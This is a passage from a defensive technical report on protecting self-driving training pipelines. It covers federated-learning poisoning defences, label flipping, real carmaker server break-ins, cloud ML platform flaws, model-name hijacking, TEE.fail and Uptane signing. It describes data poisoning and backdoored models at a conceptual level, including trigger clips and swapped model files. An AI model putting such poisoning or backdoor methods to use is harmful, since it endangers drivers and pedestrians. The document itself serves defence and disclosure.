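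FedTrident looks for this attack's effects in the last layer of the network, which has one output for each type of surface. Changing "water" labels to "dry" mainly affects the weights connected to those two outputs. The server finds the two outputs whose weights changed most and differed most between cars, then sorts the updates into two groups according to those weights. It treats the group whose updates are more alike as malicious, because cars that make the same label change tend to send similar updates.

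The server bans a car only after repeated suspicious updates. Every car starts with a rating of 0.80 and gains 0.05 whenever its update looks honest. The first suspicious update lowers the rating by 0.15, a second in a row by 0.30 and a third by 0.45. So three in a row take a new car from 0.80 to 0.65, then 0.35, then zero, and the server bans it. The server then subtracts from the model an estimate of what the car contributed in earlier rounds. This repair is approximate because other cars have since trained on the model that those contributions changed.

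With FedTrident, the attack succeeded on an average of 3.4% of the dangerous surfaces, compared with 5.2% that the models misclassified in the same way without an attack. For one network on the friction task, the rate stayed below 6% even with 40 malicious cars, while under plain averaging it reached 47%. The defence depends on the attackers being more alike than honest cars, but honest taxis that drive the same few streets might also form a tight group. The method would not directly apply to the Off-Track Attack, because a model that predicts a path has no separate output for each class.

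Poisoning can also harm fleets that train without a central server. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated cars that learn to recognise malicious radio messages by exchanging models directly with their neighbours. Sharing raised the average accuracy from 68% to 80%. When the researchers flipped all the labels in 25 of the 94 cars with data, accuracy fell to 74%. With 47 poisoned cars it was 66%, slightly worse than if every car had trained alone, and with 70 it was 53%. These averages include the poisoned cars, so they probably overstate the harm to the other cars. The researchers also poisoned the cars that had learned best on their own, which an attacker might not be able to identify. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) reports that label flipping also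 succeeded in every scenario tested in this kind of network.

### Inspecting updates without exposing drivers

*Poster: FedWM-Guard* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) has since proposed checking the predictions of driving systems that forecast the next few seconds of traffic before choosing a path. It describes an attacker whose update leaves the prediction for the next moment intact but makes an obstacle fade away several steps later. The server would run each car's version of the model through secret test scenes and compare its predictions with those of a trusted model. It would repeat the test on the combined model, in case several attackers had split a harmful change into harmless-looking pieces. After release, cars would compare the model's predictions with what their sensors then detected. The poster contains an evaluation plan but no results.

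All of these checks conflict with the privacy that motivates federated learning. An update can reveal something about the recordings used to compute it, so some systems use secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of the updates. For example, one car adds a secret random number to its update and another subtracts the same number from its own, so each update looks meaningless by itself but the total is correct. Such a server can't run Krum, a trimmed mean or a loss check in the usual way, because each requires individual updates. It could still test the combined model, but a failed test wouldn't show which car to exclude. Liu and Papadimitratos list as an open problem whether a server can test each car's update and still keep it confidential with acceptable overhead.

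## Break-ins to carmakers' servers

Nearly every attack on training described so far took place in a simulator or on a research dataset, but security researchers have used real break-ins to carmakers' servers to locate, unlock, start and move other people's cars. No published account of the break-ins below describes any change to training data or a driving model. But the break-ins show how well carmakers have protected the servers that identify cars and their owners, and a training pipeline depends on such servers to identify the source of its data.

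### Tesla's Mothership

In March 2017 Jason Hughes, who sold parts from salvaged Teslas and sometimes reported security flaws to the company, found a way to send commands to any car in its fleet. Electrek reported this in *The Big Tesla Hack*, based largely on an interview with Hughes.

Tesla had already paid Hughes $5,000 for a flaw that exposed live data on its charging stations. Hughes kept looking and found several small flaws that together gave access to a store of server images, which are copies of the software on Tesla's servers. One image was a copy of "Mothership", the back-end server that handled all remote commands to the cars and all diagnostic data from them.

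Hughes then found a flaw in Mothership itself that let him authenticate as any Tesla if he had the car's vehicle identification number (VIN). Knowing a car's VIN doesn't prove that a request comes from that car, since on many cars anyone can read the number through the windscreen. Hughes could look up VINs in a Tesla database he had also gained access to.

Electrek's reporter gave Hughes the VIN of his Model S, and Hughes told him exactly where it was. Hughes also reported the flaw to Aaron Sigel, then Tesla's head of software security, who phoned within minutes. Sigel gave him the VIN of a nearby car in California, and Hughes moved it from his home in North Carolina using Summon, a feature that drives an empty car a few dozen feet forwards or backwards.

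Tesla's staff worked overnight and fixed the main flaw within hours, then fixed the other flaws in the chain over the next few days. Tesla paid Hughes $50,000, several times its usual maximum.

Hughes moved only one car, so his control of the entire fleet is an inference. The inference is strong because the flaw worked with any VIN and Hughes did not choose the car used in the reporter's test. The damage he could have done was limited mainly by what a Tesla could do without a driver in 2017.

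### Tesla's Senate testimony

Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), a hearing on self-driving cars held on 4 February. In his spoken answers, he said that nobody had been able to take control of Tesla's vehicles ("the answer is simply no") and that the driving controls are in a central layer that nobody can access from outside the car. His written statement, *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), does not mention break-ins, but says that Tesla trained its driverless software on more than 6.5 billion miles of real driving.

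Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* called the denial false, citing Mothership and a 2016 case in which researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, controlled a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away. But Electrek acknowledged that the researchers in both cases reported the flaws instead of exploiting them, and that Tesla fixed the flaws quickly. It knew of no evidence that a malicious attacker had ever taken control of a Tesla, and experts had told it that the company's security was much better than in 2017.

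Moravy may be right about the central layer in current cars, but such a layer would not have stopped Hughes. He did not need to break into the driving controls, because the car was designed to carry out Summon commands from Tesla's server. The Keen Security Lab case contradicts Moravy more directly, since those researchers did reach the brakes.

### Two carmakers' login servers

On 7 November 2026, security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry published accounts of two break-ins without naming the carmakers. They had previously found ways to control cars from ten other brands, including Honda, Ford, Porsche and Kia.

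*Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026) describes how researchers broke into the servers that log customers in to two carmakers' phone apps in early 2026. Both carmakers used ForgeRock, a commercial platform for managing accounts. The servers still had an administrator console that ForgeRock advises customers to remove or protect, and the console accepted the default password (The Hacker News, *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers*, 2026). A filter blocked access to the console from the internet, but the researchers got past it and were able to run their own code on the login servers.

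From there they could log in as any customer whose account those servers managed. This let them see the location and telemetry of a customer's connected car, lock and unlock its doors, and start and stop its engine. The Hacker News reports that in February 2026 they unlocked and started a test car while its owner stood beside it. They used only their own cars and those of consenting owners, all in the United States, although the servers also handled customers elsewhere.

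A victim would have had little chance of noticing, because the owner stayed logged in to the app even after the researchers changed the account's email address and password. The researchers could also redirect the app's alerts to their own phone. After they reported the problem, both carmakers fixed it within about two hours and replaced the affected credentials.

In *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, Shah (2026) describes work with Curry in July 2026 on one carmaker's Australian systems. An administration tool for the carmaker's staff was open to the internet. Its login page sent every visitor code containing secret keys, and many of the tool's functions required only those keys. With the keys, the researchers could look up customers' accounts and add themselves as a second user. The tool couldn't send commands to a car, so they turned to the server that managed customers'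 identities.

The researchers found administrator credentials for that server in other publicly accessible code. The carmaker had meant these for its staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the researchers combined the credentials with a way around another filter and a misconfigured second login step to take over accounts and unlock cars. An attacker could have started with only a number plate, because Australian registration websites make it fairly easy to find the matching VIN.

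The Hacker News says that the Australian systems served the same brands as the American ones, and that the two attacks together reached cars in Australia, the United States and Canada. If so, the carmakers that fixed the American servers in two hours missed related weaknesses in Australia, where the researchers got in months later. Mascellino points out that Shah doesn't say when the Australian flaws were reported or whether the carmaker has fixed them. Neither post mentions malicious use or says whether the researchers looked for signs of it.

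### A survey of 413 reported flaws

These cases come from people who went looking for weak servers, so they can't show how common such weaknesses are. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology looked more broadly, analysing 413 flaws in automotive software that appeared in public records, mainly the US National Vulnerability Database, between January 2022 and September 2024.

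*Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that external applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, or about 150, while chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5% and telematics for 14.8%. *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade. If the researchers used the same categories for both periods, the earlier share was a little over 12%.

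A larger share may partly reflect where researchers choose to look. It does not mean that cars themselves have become safer, since the number of flaws inside them may also have grown.

A reported flaw also hasn't necessarily been used in an attack. About 45% of the 413 reported flaws had a high severity rating, but only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Basu told Öz that the study can't establish what share of cars someone could hack.

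The survey may also miss many failures like those Shah and Curry found, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software products, whereas the two carmakers had misconfigured a sound product. Still, Basu's comments in Delaryd (2026), *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare*, fit the American case closely. She was surprised by how basic some of the weaknesses were, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

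### How far these intruders were from the training data

Hughes could act as a car, while Shah and Curry could act as a car's owner. Cars supply camera clips for training sets, so someone who can pose as any car might be able to forge its data. An owner's app displays telemetry and sends commands, but it has no obvious reason to supply clips.

A later flaw in Tesla's Fleet Telemetry, server software that receives data streamed from cars, made this kind of forgery possible. According to GitLab's *Tesla Fleet Telemetry allows spoofing telemetry for arbitrary vehicles*, an attacker who had extracted the key and certificate from one car could use them to pose as any other car to the server. The advisory does not mention training data.

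An attacker who can pose as many cars could also get around limits on what each car can upload. Under the patent's limit of one clip per car every 30 minutes, a single car would need 125 hours to send 250 poisoned clips, but an attacker posing as 250 cars could send them within half an hour. The attacker could also weaken the voting scheme that confines each car's clips to one slice of the data by spreading the poisoned clips over as many cars as necessary.

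The forged clips would still have to match what the carmaker was collecting, look like real footage and pass review. If each car also signed its clips with a key stored in secure hardware, bypassing the server's login would not let the attacker produce valid signatures.

An intruder who could command the cars might be able to skew the training data without forging any clips. If the intruder used the server in Tesla's patented design to switch off the trigger classifier for night-time cyclists, the next training set would have too few of them. This, too, is an inference from the design, and nobody is known to have tried it.

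To change existing data or the model itself, an intruder on one of these servers would have to reach other systems as well:

| Aim | Further systems the intruder would need |
|---|---|
| Add forged clips | The upload service and, if cars sign their clips, the keys inside the cars |
| Alter clips or labels already collected | The training data store or the labelling system |
| Alter the model during or after training | The training servers or the store of finished models |
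| Send a different model to the fleet | The release server and a way to get the file signed |

A server that logs customers in to an app does not need access to any of these. It may have access anyway, depending on how the carmaker has set up its network and passwords, which outsiders can rarely see. Minor flaws led Hughes to copies of Tesla's servers and later to a network connection meant for developers. If those systems had also held credentials for the training store, he could have reached that store too.

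Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles* identifies the cloud systems that build, sign and distribute over-the-air updates as the greatest risk to those updates. This is consistent with the table, since an intruder in those systems would already have passed most of the barriers.

### Separate identities for staff, cars and releases

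A carmaker can limit the damage from a break-in by giving staff, cars, owners and release systems separate identities with different permissions. A car's identity should allow it to upload its own data and download approved software. The server should take the car's VIN from its certificate and reject any message that names another car. Staff should have personal accounts with a second login step, and the tools they use should not be open to the internet. No customer server should be able to use or create the release system's identity.

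The Australian administration tool shows the value and the limits of this separation. The tool could not command cars, which stopped the researchers there, but control of the identity server made it possible to pose as any customer, so the tool's restrictions no longer mattered. For risky commands, a carmaker could require proof that the identity server cannot create, such as a signature from a key stored in the owner's phone and registered with the car. An attacker who changed the owner's password would still lack that key. The drawback is that owners who lost their phones would have to register new ones at the car, because a remote reset would bring back the same weakness.

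Releases need a stricter rule because each one reaches many cars. Lars Moravy told the senators that two people at Tesla must approve a firmware upload, each with an individual key (CEOInterviews, *Lars Moravy on liability*, 2026). With this rule, one stolen staff account would not be enough to release a malicious file. However, the rule doesn't protect the training data, because two honest employees could approve a poisoned model that had passed all its tests.

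The training data store therefore needs separate permissions for each role. The upload service could be allowed to add clips but not change or delete them, and annotators to add labels but not alter images. An intruder who took over the upload service could then add forged clips, but could not delete existing clips of pedestrians at night.

### Separate secrets for test and live systems

Test systems usually have weaker protection than live ones, and more people handle their passwords. This is tolerable if a test password works only on the test system. In the Australian case, credentials meant for the test system helped the researchers take over real accounts on the live system.

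A carmaker should generate different credentials for its test and live systems and set up the live system to reject test credentials. It can also scan code for passwords and keys before publishing it. Replacing a leaked password is not enough if the next version of the code contains the new one.

Engineers often test changes to a training pipeline on a small copy of the data before running them on the full collection. If the test uses the same cloud credentials as the full run, anyone who obtains them from a poorly protected test script can edit the data used to train the fleet's next model.

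Both carmakers had put filters in front of systems they could have taken off the internet. Shah writes that the Australian carmaker had made a real effort with its filter, but suspects that the filter was there to compensate for a system known to be weak. A filter has to recognise every disguised form of a forbidden request, because an attacker needs only one that it misses.

### Limits on commands to many cars

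Even with good passwords, a carmaker should assume that someone will eventually get in, and limit how many cars an intruder can affect before staff respond. Restricting each account to its own cars would not be enough against an attack like Shah and Curry's, because an intruder could open a separate session for every customer. The server should also limit how many cars can be affected across the whole fleet.

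Limiting how many remote commands a server accepts per minute can reduce the number of cars an intruder reaches. If owners of 1.3 million cars each send two commands a day, the server receives an average of about 1,800 a minute. With a limit of 2,000 a minute, an intruder could add about 200. In the two hours that the carmakers took to fix the American servers, the intruder could command about 24,000 cars, or less than 2% of the fleet. Without a limit, an intruder using a server that can send 50,000 commands a minute could reach every car in 26 minutes.

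Real traffic is less even, so the limit should vary with the time of day. A limit high enough for the morning rush would let an intruder send far more commands at 3 am. An intruder could also use up the allowance and block real owners from unlocking their cars. The server should alert staff well before traffic reaches the limit, and staff need a quick way to suspend remote commands for the accounts under attack.

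The car itself should enforce some limits, because an intruder who controls the server can switch off the server's checks. A car could refuse to move by remote command unless it detects its owner's phone nearby, which would have stopped Hughes from moving a car on the other side of the country. Nordqvist similarly argues that vehicles need internal controls even when the login is secure, but that these controls can't protect data exposed on a server.

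Commands that affect training need different limits, since they may do no visible harm for months. A carmaker could require a second person to approve any change to what the whole fleet collects, try the change on a few hundred cars first, and compare incoming clips with the previous week's. If the number of clips showing cyclists at night fell suddenly, staff would then look for the cause.

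## What a carmaker must trust its cloud provider to do

A carmaker can enforce limits like these on servers it runs itself. On rented computers, it also relies on the provider's platform (the software that stores files and runs jobs) and on the provider's staff, who administer that software and have access to the machines. Much still depends on the carmaker, which decides which accounts can open which files and where to keep the keys.

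The table shows what each party could do to a training pipeline, inferred from how cloud services generally work. It does not record actual misuse.

| Party | Stored clips and labels | Training jobs | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's platform | Can read and change files through automatic accounts, as far as their permissions allow | Starts each job and gives it data and credentials | Stores, copies and loads the file |
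| Provider's staff | Could read files if they can use the decryption keys, and could delete them even without the keys | Could read or change the job's memory, unless the hardware prevents it | Could copy or replace the file |
| Carmaker | Can read, change and delete everything, and decides who else can | Chooses the code and the data | Approves and exports the file |

Encrypting stored files keeps the provider's staff out only if they can't use the keys. If the provider manages the keys, encryption protects against a stolen disk but not against an administrator with enough access. A carmaker can keep the keys elsewhere, but a training job needs decrypted clips, so the keys have to reach the provider's machines.

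### The Volkswagen exposure

In December 2024 the magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, revealed that outsiders could access data from about 800,000 of Volkswagen Group's electric cars. CARIAD, which also runs the platform for camera clips from customers' cars, kept the data in Amazon's cloud.

The security researcher Flüpke and the data journalist Michael Kreil gave the most detailed first-hand account in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), a talk at the CCC's annual congress. They said the exposed data included more than 15 million registration records, each with a VIN and a user ID. More than 600,000 other records linked user IDs to names and email addresses, and some also contained phone numbers, home addresses or dates of birth. The largest part was 9.5 terabytes of status messages from 807,357 cars, which included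 about 893 million positions.

The positions had six decimal places for 468,721 of the cars and one for the other 338,636. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so six decimal places locate a parked car to about 11 cm, and one decimal place to about 11 km. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports that the precise positions came from Volkswagen and Seat models. Flüpke and Kreil say Volkswagen had forgotten to shorten them.

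The breach began with a diagnostic function that CARIAD had left switched on, which let anyone who found the right web address download a copy of an application's memory. Programs need their passwords in memory while they run, so the copy contained them. According to Steevens, in *Comment on the VW data breach*, the copy included credentials for Amazon's storage and secrets for Volkswagen's identity service. *38c3*, a blog post by someone who attended the talk, adds that the secrets could be used to impersonate any user.

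The errors were all the customer's, and none of these accounts describes a fault at Amazon, whose storage opened for a valid key as designed. Digital Trends reports that the mistake entered CARIAD's system in summer 2024 without the company noticing. The CCC told CARIAD on 26 November, and heise online reports that CARIAD responded within hours. Volkswagen still forgot to deactivate one of the exposed passwords, according to Flüpke and Kreil.

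CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024) quotes Volkswagen as saying that the Chaos Computer Club (CCC) had bypassed several security mechanisms in a "very complex, multi-stage process", and could identify people only by combining different datasets. But the user ID appeared in both the registration records and the customer records, so matching a car to a name took little more than looking up the ID. Volkswagen also said that nobody except the CCC had accessed the data, which can't be quite right, because an anonymous source had found the data and passed it to the CCC.

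For a training pipeline, the most important question is whether an intruder could have changed the data. The public accounts describe only reading and copying. Volkswagen said that the CCC never had access to the cars, but that doesn't show whether the storage keys allowed writing. Amazon's customers can issue keys that allow only reading files or also overwriting them, and nobody has published the permissions of CARIAD's keys. The memory came from services with "dataloader" in their names, and software that loads data often has to write it somewhere. This is only a hint that the keys allowed writing, and Flüpke and Kreil suspected that the storage held backups from a larger pool.

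CARIAD said it had collected the data to improve batteries and their software. An intruder with write access might have distorted that work by altering temperature or charging records. There is no evidence that the exposure reached driving models. The data protection authority of Lower Saxony (LfD Niedersachsen), Volkswagen's home state, wrote in its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* that, according to its findings so far, the plan to collect camera clips from customers' cars had no connection with the exposure.

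### Training jobs with too many permissions

In the Volkswagen case, the customer made the mistake, and the platform worked properly. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, have also found faults in a platform itself, Google's Vertex AI, which is a service for training, storing and running models.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (November 2024) describes two flaws in Google's Vertex AI. A customer's training job runs on machines in a separate area that belongs to Google and fetches the customer's data using an automatic account called a service agent. The researchers started a job containing their own code and used it to obtain the service agent's credentials.

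The service agent had far more access than the job needed. It could create, read, change and delete any storage bucket (a cloud folder) in the customer's project, and read every table in the project's main database service. Any user who could start a training job could gain all of this access. At a carmaker with the same set-up, a junior engineer who could start jobs but not open the data store could have deleted clips of cyclists at night from it.

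The second flaw let an attacker copy models but not change them. Unit 42 deployed a model file containing malicious code and could then download every other model deployed in the same project, including other teams' models. An attacker could have stolen a carmaker's driving models this way if the carmaker had tried out a malicious model from a public website. Google fixed both flaws.

A similar problem appeared in March 2026 in another part of Vertex AI, the one that runs AI agents. VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* reports that Unit 42 used a malicious agent to obtain its service agent's credentials and read data in the customer's project. Google responded by explaining the permissions more clearly in its documentation. According to Security Point Break (2026), Google now also recommends that customers replace the default account with their own, with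 only the permissions it needs. A carmaker must therefore do part of the repair itself, and if it keeps the default account, it may keep the excess permissions.

### Models fetched by name

Engineers rarely train a large model from scratch and often start with a published one. Many of these are on Hugging Face, a website that identifies each model by its author's name and a title. In 2025 Unit 42 reported that when an author deleted their account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model under the same title. Software that downloaded the model by name would then get the replacement.

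The problem also reached customers who never used Hugging Face directly, because Google and Microsoft offer many of its models in their own catalogues. Unit 42 found models in both catalogues from Hugging Face account names that no longer existed. For each catalogue, it registered one of these names, uploaded a model with hidden code, and deployed it as a customer would. On Google's platform, the researchers gained access to a closed-off container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they gained the permissions of the machine that ran the model, which could have been a first step into the rest of the customer's cloud.

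A missing model normally causes an error that engineers notice. They may not get one if the model's author transferred it to a new owner before deleting the original account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so everything keeps working until someone registers the old name and the redirection stops. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with reusable names.

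Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose authors have disappeared. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it reports no change by either and considers the problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone. A carmaker can protect itself by requesting one exact version, identified by a fingerprint of its contents, or by checking the model once and keeping its own copy.

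Unit 42's replacement models ran code that opened a connection to the researchers, which a network monitor might detect. An attacker targeting cars could instead upload a model that worked normally except for a backdoor, hoping that a carmaker would use it to label clips.

### A model swapped within three seconds

To exploit *ModeLeak*, an attacker needed some access to the customer's project or had to get the customer to deploy a malicious model. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) describes an attack on Vertex AI that required neither. The attack exploited Google's Python software kit, which customers run on their own computers to upload models.

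If the customer didn't specify a storage bucket for the upload, the kit generated a bucket name from the customer's project ID and the region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google's cloud, and project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name and create the bucket first. The kit checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it sent the model to the attacker's bucket.

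In Unit 42's test, a small program in the attacker's account detected the new file after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement at about 2.5 seconds. The model was saved in pickle, a common Python format that can run code as soon as a program opens the file, so the attacker's code ran when the customer deployed the model.

The attack worked only if the default bucket did not exist yet, so customers who had already used it in that region were safe. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of real attacks. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random part to the bucket's name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. Customers had to install the new version themselves because the flaw was in software on their computers.

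The swap would have been easy to detect because the original file was 601 bytes long and the replacement was 2,945. A carmaker could catch even a replacement of the same length by comparing the file's fingerprints before and after the upload, provided the original fingerprint is stored where the attacker can't change it.

These Vertex AI and Microsoft tests show that a major platform can give a job, a model or even a stranger more access than the customer intended. None of them involved a carmaker or showed that a driving model was at risk, and a flaw in Google's service implies nothing specific about Amazon's, which Rivian and CARIAD use. The main reason for caution is that Unit 42 found service agents with excessive permissions in 2024 and again in 2026.

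### Confidential computing

Even if a cloud platform has no security flaws, its administrators could misuse their access. No public report appears to describe a cloud employee altering a carmaker's training data, but an outsider would be unlikely to hear of it. Providers limit and record their employees' access, but customers mostly have to trust that these controls work.

Confidential computing is meant to reduce this trust. It uses a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment. *TEE.fail*, a 2025 study of attacks on this technology, describes its promise as keeping data private and computations correct on servers that the user does not control. A training run would go roughly as follows:

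1. The carmaker encrypts its clips, uploads them, and keeps the decryption key on a server of its own.
2. The provider starts the training program in the protected area. The processor encrypts everything the program writes to memory, with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret attestation key, together with a random number that the carmaker's server has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.
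4. The carmaker's server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and the fingerprint against a list of approved programs. If both are right, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that only this program can read.
5. The program decrypts the clips, trains the model and encrypts the result before storing it.

An administrator who copies the memory sees only encrypted data. If the administrator changes the program, its fingerprint also changes, so the carmaker's server withholds the key. Training a driving model also requires graphics processors, which need the same protection. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia shipped its first processor with this protection, the H100, in 2023, and Google announced protected clusters of H100s in May 2025.

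Confidential computing does not protect against poisoned training data. If 250 clips contain an attacker's trigger, the approved program will train the model on them as designed, and the chip will correctly verify that the approved program ran. A carmaker can add a fingerprint of the whole dataset to the approved list so that nobody can swap clips between approval and training. But the fingerprint won't reveal a clip that was poisoned at the roadside, because that clip is already in the dataset when the carmaker computes the fingerprint.

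The fingerprint usually covers the program as it starts, not everything it loads later. If an approved program opened a pickle file that an attacker had replaced, the attacker's code would run inside the protected area and could read the clips. The program therefore has to check the fingerprint of every file it opens.

Confidential computing might not have prevented the Volkswagen exposure. Flüpke and Kreil recommend encrypting all private data, which would have made the files unreadable to anyone who had only the stolen storage keys. But those keys came from an application that published its own memory. If that application also had to decrypt the data, the same download would have contained the decryption keys.

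### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could break this protection. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device that records the data passing between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device cost less than $1,000 to build from ordinary electronic parts, and that researchers had published two related attacks a few weeks earlier.

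The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt it in a predictable way, as SC Media explains. In simplified form,

encrypted value = E(key, address, value)

where E is the encryption function. Nothing on the right changes with time, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can't read the values but can see when one repeats. When a program signs something with a secret key, the values it writes depend partly on the key. By matching the repetitions to known steps of the calculation, an attacker can work out the key.

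The researchers extracted attestation keys this way from fully updated machines that the chip makers' systems still classed as trustworthy. An attacker with such a key can forge the signed statement in step 3. The carmaker's server would accept the forgery as proof that an approved program was running on a genuine chip, and would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker could read the clips or change the training. The researchers showed that stolen keys could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors.

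SecurityWeek stresses that the attack requires physical access. A data-centre technician could attach the device, as could someone who intercepted a server during delivery, but an intruder who broke in over the internet, as in the cases involving carmakers' login servers, could not. If a carmaker accepts a statement from any genuine chip, an attacker might take a key from a server they had bought and then divert the training job to their own machine. Diverting the job would probably still require help from inside the provider or control of its network. A carmaker could make this harder by accepting only chips that the provider has listed as its own, though it would then have to trust the list.

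AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but says that AMD plans no mitigation, because its technology isn't meant to resist physical attacks. According to SC Media, Intel doesn't plan one either. AMD's position is consistent with its technical documentation, but the guarantee is narrower than the general promise of confidential computing suggests. Confidential computing protects a carmaker much better against an administrator who works through software than against one who tampers with the hardware. To prevent physical attacks, the carmaker depends on the provider's locks, cameras and staff checks.

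Other attacks need only software. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first attack to defeat, without physical access, AMD's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights in 2024. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors could accept malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a chip works. Chip makers can often correct such flaws with an update, so a carmaker should have its server reject chips without the latest one.

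### Renting or owning the training computers

A carmaker could avoid relying on the provider's staff and platform by buying its own training computers, but it would then have to do the provider's security work itself, and many companies do this badly. Lower Saxony's data protection authority, LfD Niedersachsen, searched for vulnerable email servers and found 40 companies in the state running their own Microsoft Exchange servers with a critical flaw for which a patch was already available. The companies fixed the flaw soon after the authority contacted them, so most had probably overlooked it. A year later, the authority wrote in its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* that companies too often lacked the awareness or resources for effective IT security.

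These were companies of all kinds. A large carmaker can afford better specialists than most of them, but it would still struggle to match a provider whose researchers find flaws in AMD's processors. Google also finished correcting the upload kit in less than six weeks, and its daily catalogue scan protects every customer without any work on their part.

A cloud provider's failure can affect many customers at once. Suppose ten carmakers each run their own computers, and each has a 5% chance per year of a serious break-in. Together they average 0.5 break-ins a year, but if the break-ins are independent, the chance of all ten happening in the same year is about 1 in 10 trillion. Now suppose all ten rent from a provider with a 1% chance per year of a failure that exposes every customer. The average falls to 0.1 break-ins a year, but about once a century all ten fleets are exposed together.

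These figures are invented, and real failures are usually narrower. The attack in *ModeLeak* did not give one customer access to another's project, and the upload attack had to target customers individually. But a program can do that to many customers, and Unit 42 says a language model helped it find the vulnerable code much faster than manual analysis would have. Depending on one provider also carries political risks, which LfD Niedersachsen raises about companies from outside Europe.

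A carmaker that owns its computers can still make mistakes. CARIAD could have left the same diagnostic function running on its own servers. The consequences might have been smaller, because storage on an internal network is often unreachable from outside even with the right password, whereas a cloud storage key may work from anywhere. A carmaker that rents storage can get much of the same protection by accepting keys only from its own network addresses and replacing them every few hours.

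For most carmakers, renting is probably the safer choice, provided they keep a few things outside the provider's control. The most useful is a list of cryptographic fingerprints of every approved clip, label file and model, stored on a computer the provider doesn't run. The carmaker could then detect any later change to those files, whether the cause was a platform flaw, an administrator or a thief with a storage key. The list can't show that a training job actually used the approved clips. For that, the carmaker needs attestation, or a second training run on other computers to check whether the two models behave alike.

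## Signing and releasing a model to every car

Once a model has passed its tests, the carmaker has to deliver it unchanged to every car. Carmakers usually protect the file with a digital signature. The carmaker computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and each car checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the file. If the carmaker relies on a single key, anyone who steals it can sign a file that every car will accept.

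Uptane, an open framework for updating vehicle software, aims to limit what an attacker can do after such a theft. The current version of its standard, 2.1.0, dates from June 2023, according to Uptane's *Changelog* (2023). An update can contain code, data or both, so a carmaker can deliver a driving model the same way as any other software.

### Two repositories and four roles

Uptane divides the work between two servers. The Image repository holds complete software files, called images, and signed lists of their names, sizes and fingerprints. People run it and might change its contents every two weeks or every month. The Director repository sends each car instructions on which files to install. It runs automatically, using a database of the carmaker's vehicles and their control units, the computers that run the brakes, the battery and other parts.

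In outline, an update works as follows:

1. The car sends the Director a signed report of the software on its control units.
2. The Director checks the report against its database, chooses the files this car needs and signs a list of them.
3. The car looks up the same files in the Image repository's lists and compares the sizes and fingerprints. If they differ, it stops.
4. The car downloads the files and installs only those whose fingerprints match.

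Each repository has four signing roles. Root signs the list of public keys that cars should trust, so it can replace a stolen key. Targets signs a list of the files' fingerprints and sizes. Snapshot signs a record of which versions of the Targets lists belong together, and Timestamp signs a short notice of the latest Snapshot record. In the Image repository, Targets can let a supplier sign for its own products, such as brake software.

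The Director must sign a new list whenever a car requests one, so its Targets, Snapshot and Timestamp keys are kept online, where its server can use them. Its Root key stays offline, perhaps on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. In the Image repository, the Root, Targets and supplier keys stay offline.

Important roles need several signatures. Uptane's deployment guide suggests five of eight administrators for Root and three of four for the Image repository's Targets role. Suppose each of those four keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that an attacker gets at least three is

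4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about 1 in 250,000. The thefts would not be independent if all four keys were in the same safe. Requiring several signatures doesn't help with the Director's online keys, because an intruder on the server can use them all.

### What a stolen key gives an attacker

The table assumes that the carmaker follows the guide and that the car's main update computer makes all the checks.

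| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One of the Image repository's four Targets keys | Nothing without two more |
| The Director's Targets key | Install malicious software on control units that make only partial checks, if the attacker can also send messages inside the car |
| All the Director's online keys | Choose which genuine files a car installs, including files that don't work together, or withhold updates |
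| Enough of a supplier's keys to sign its files | Sign malicious software for that supplier's control units, but not deliver it |
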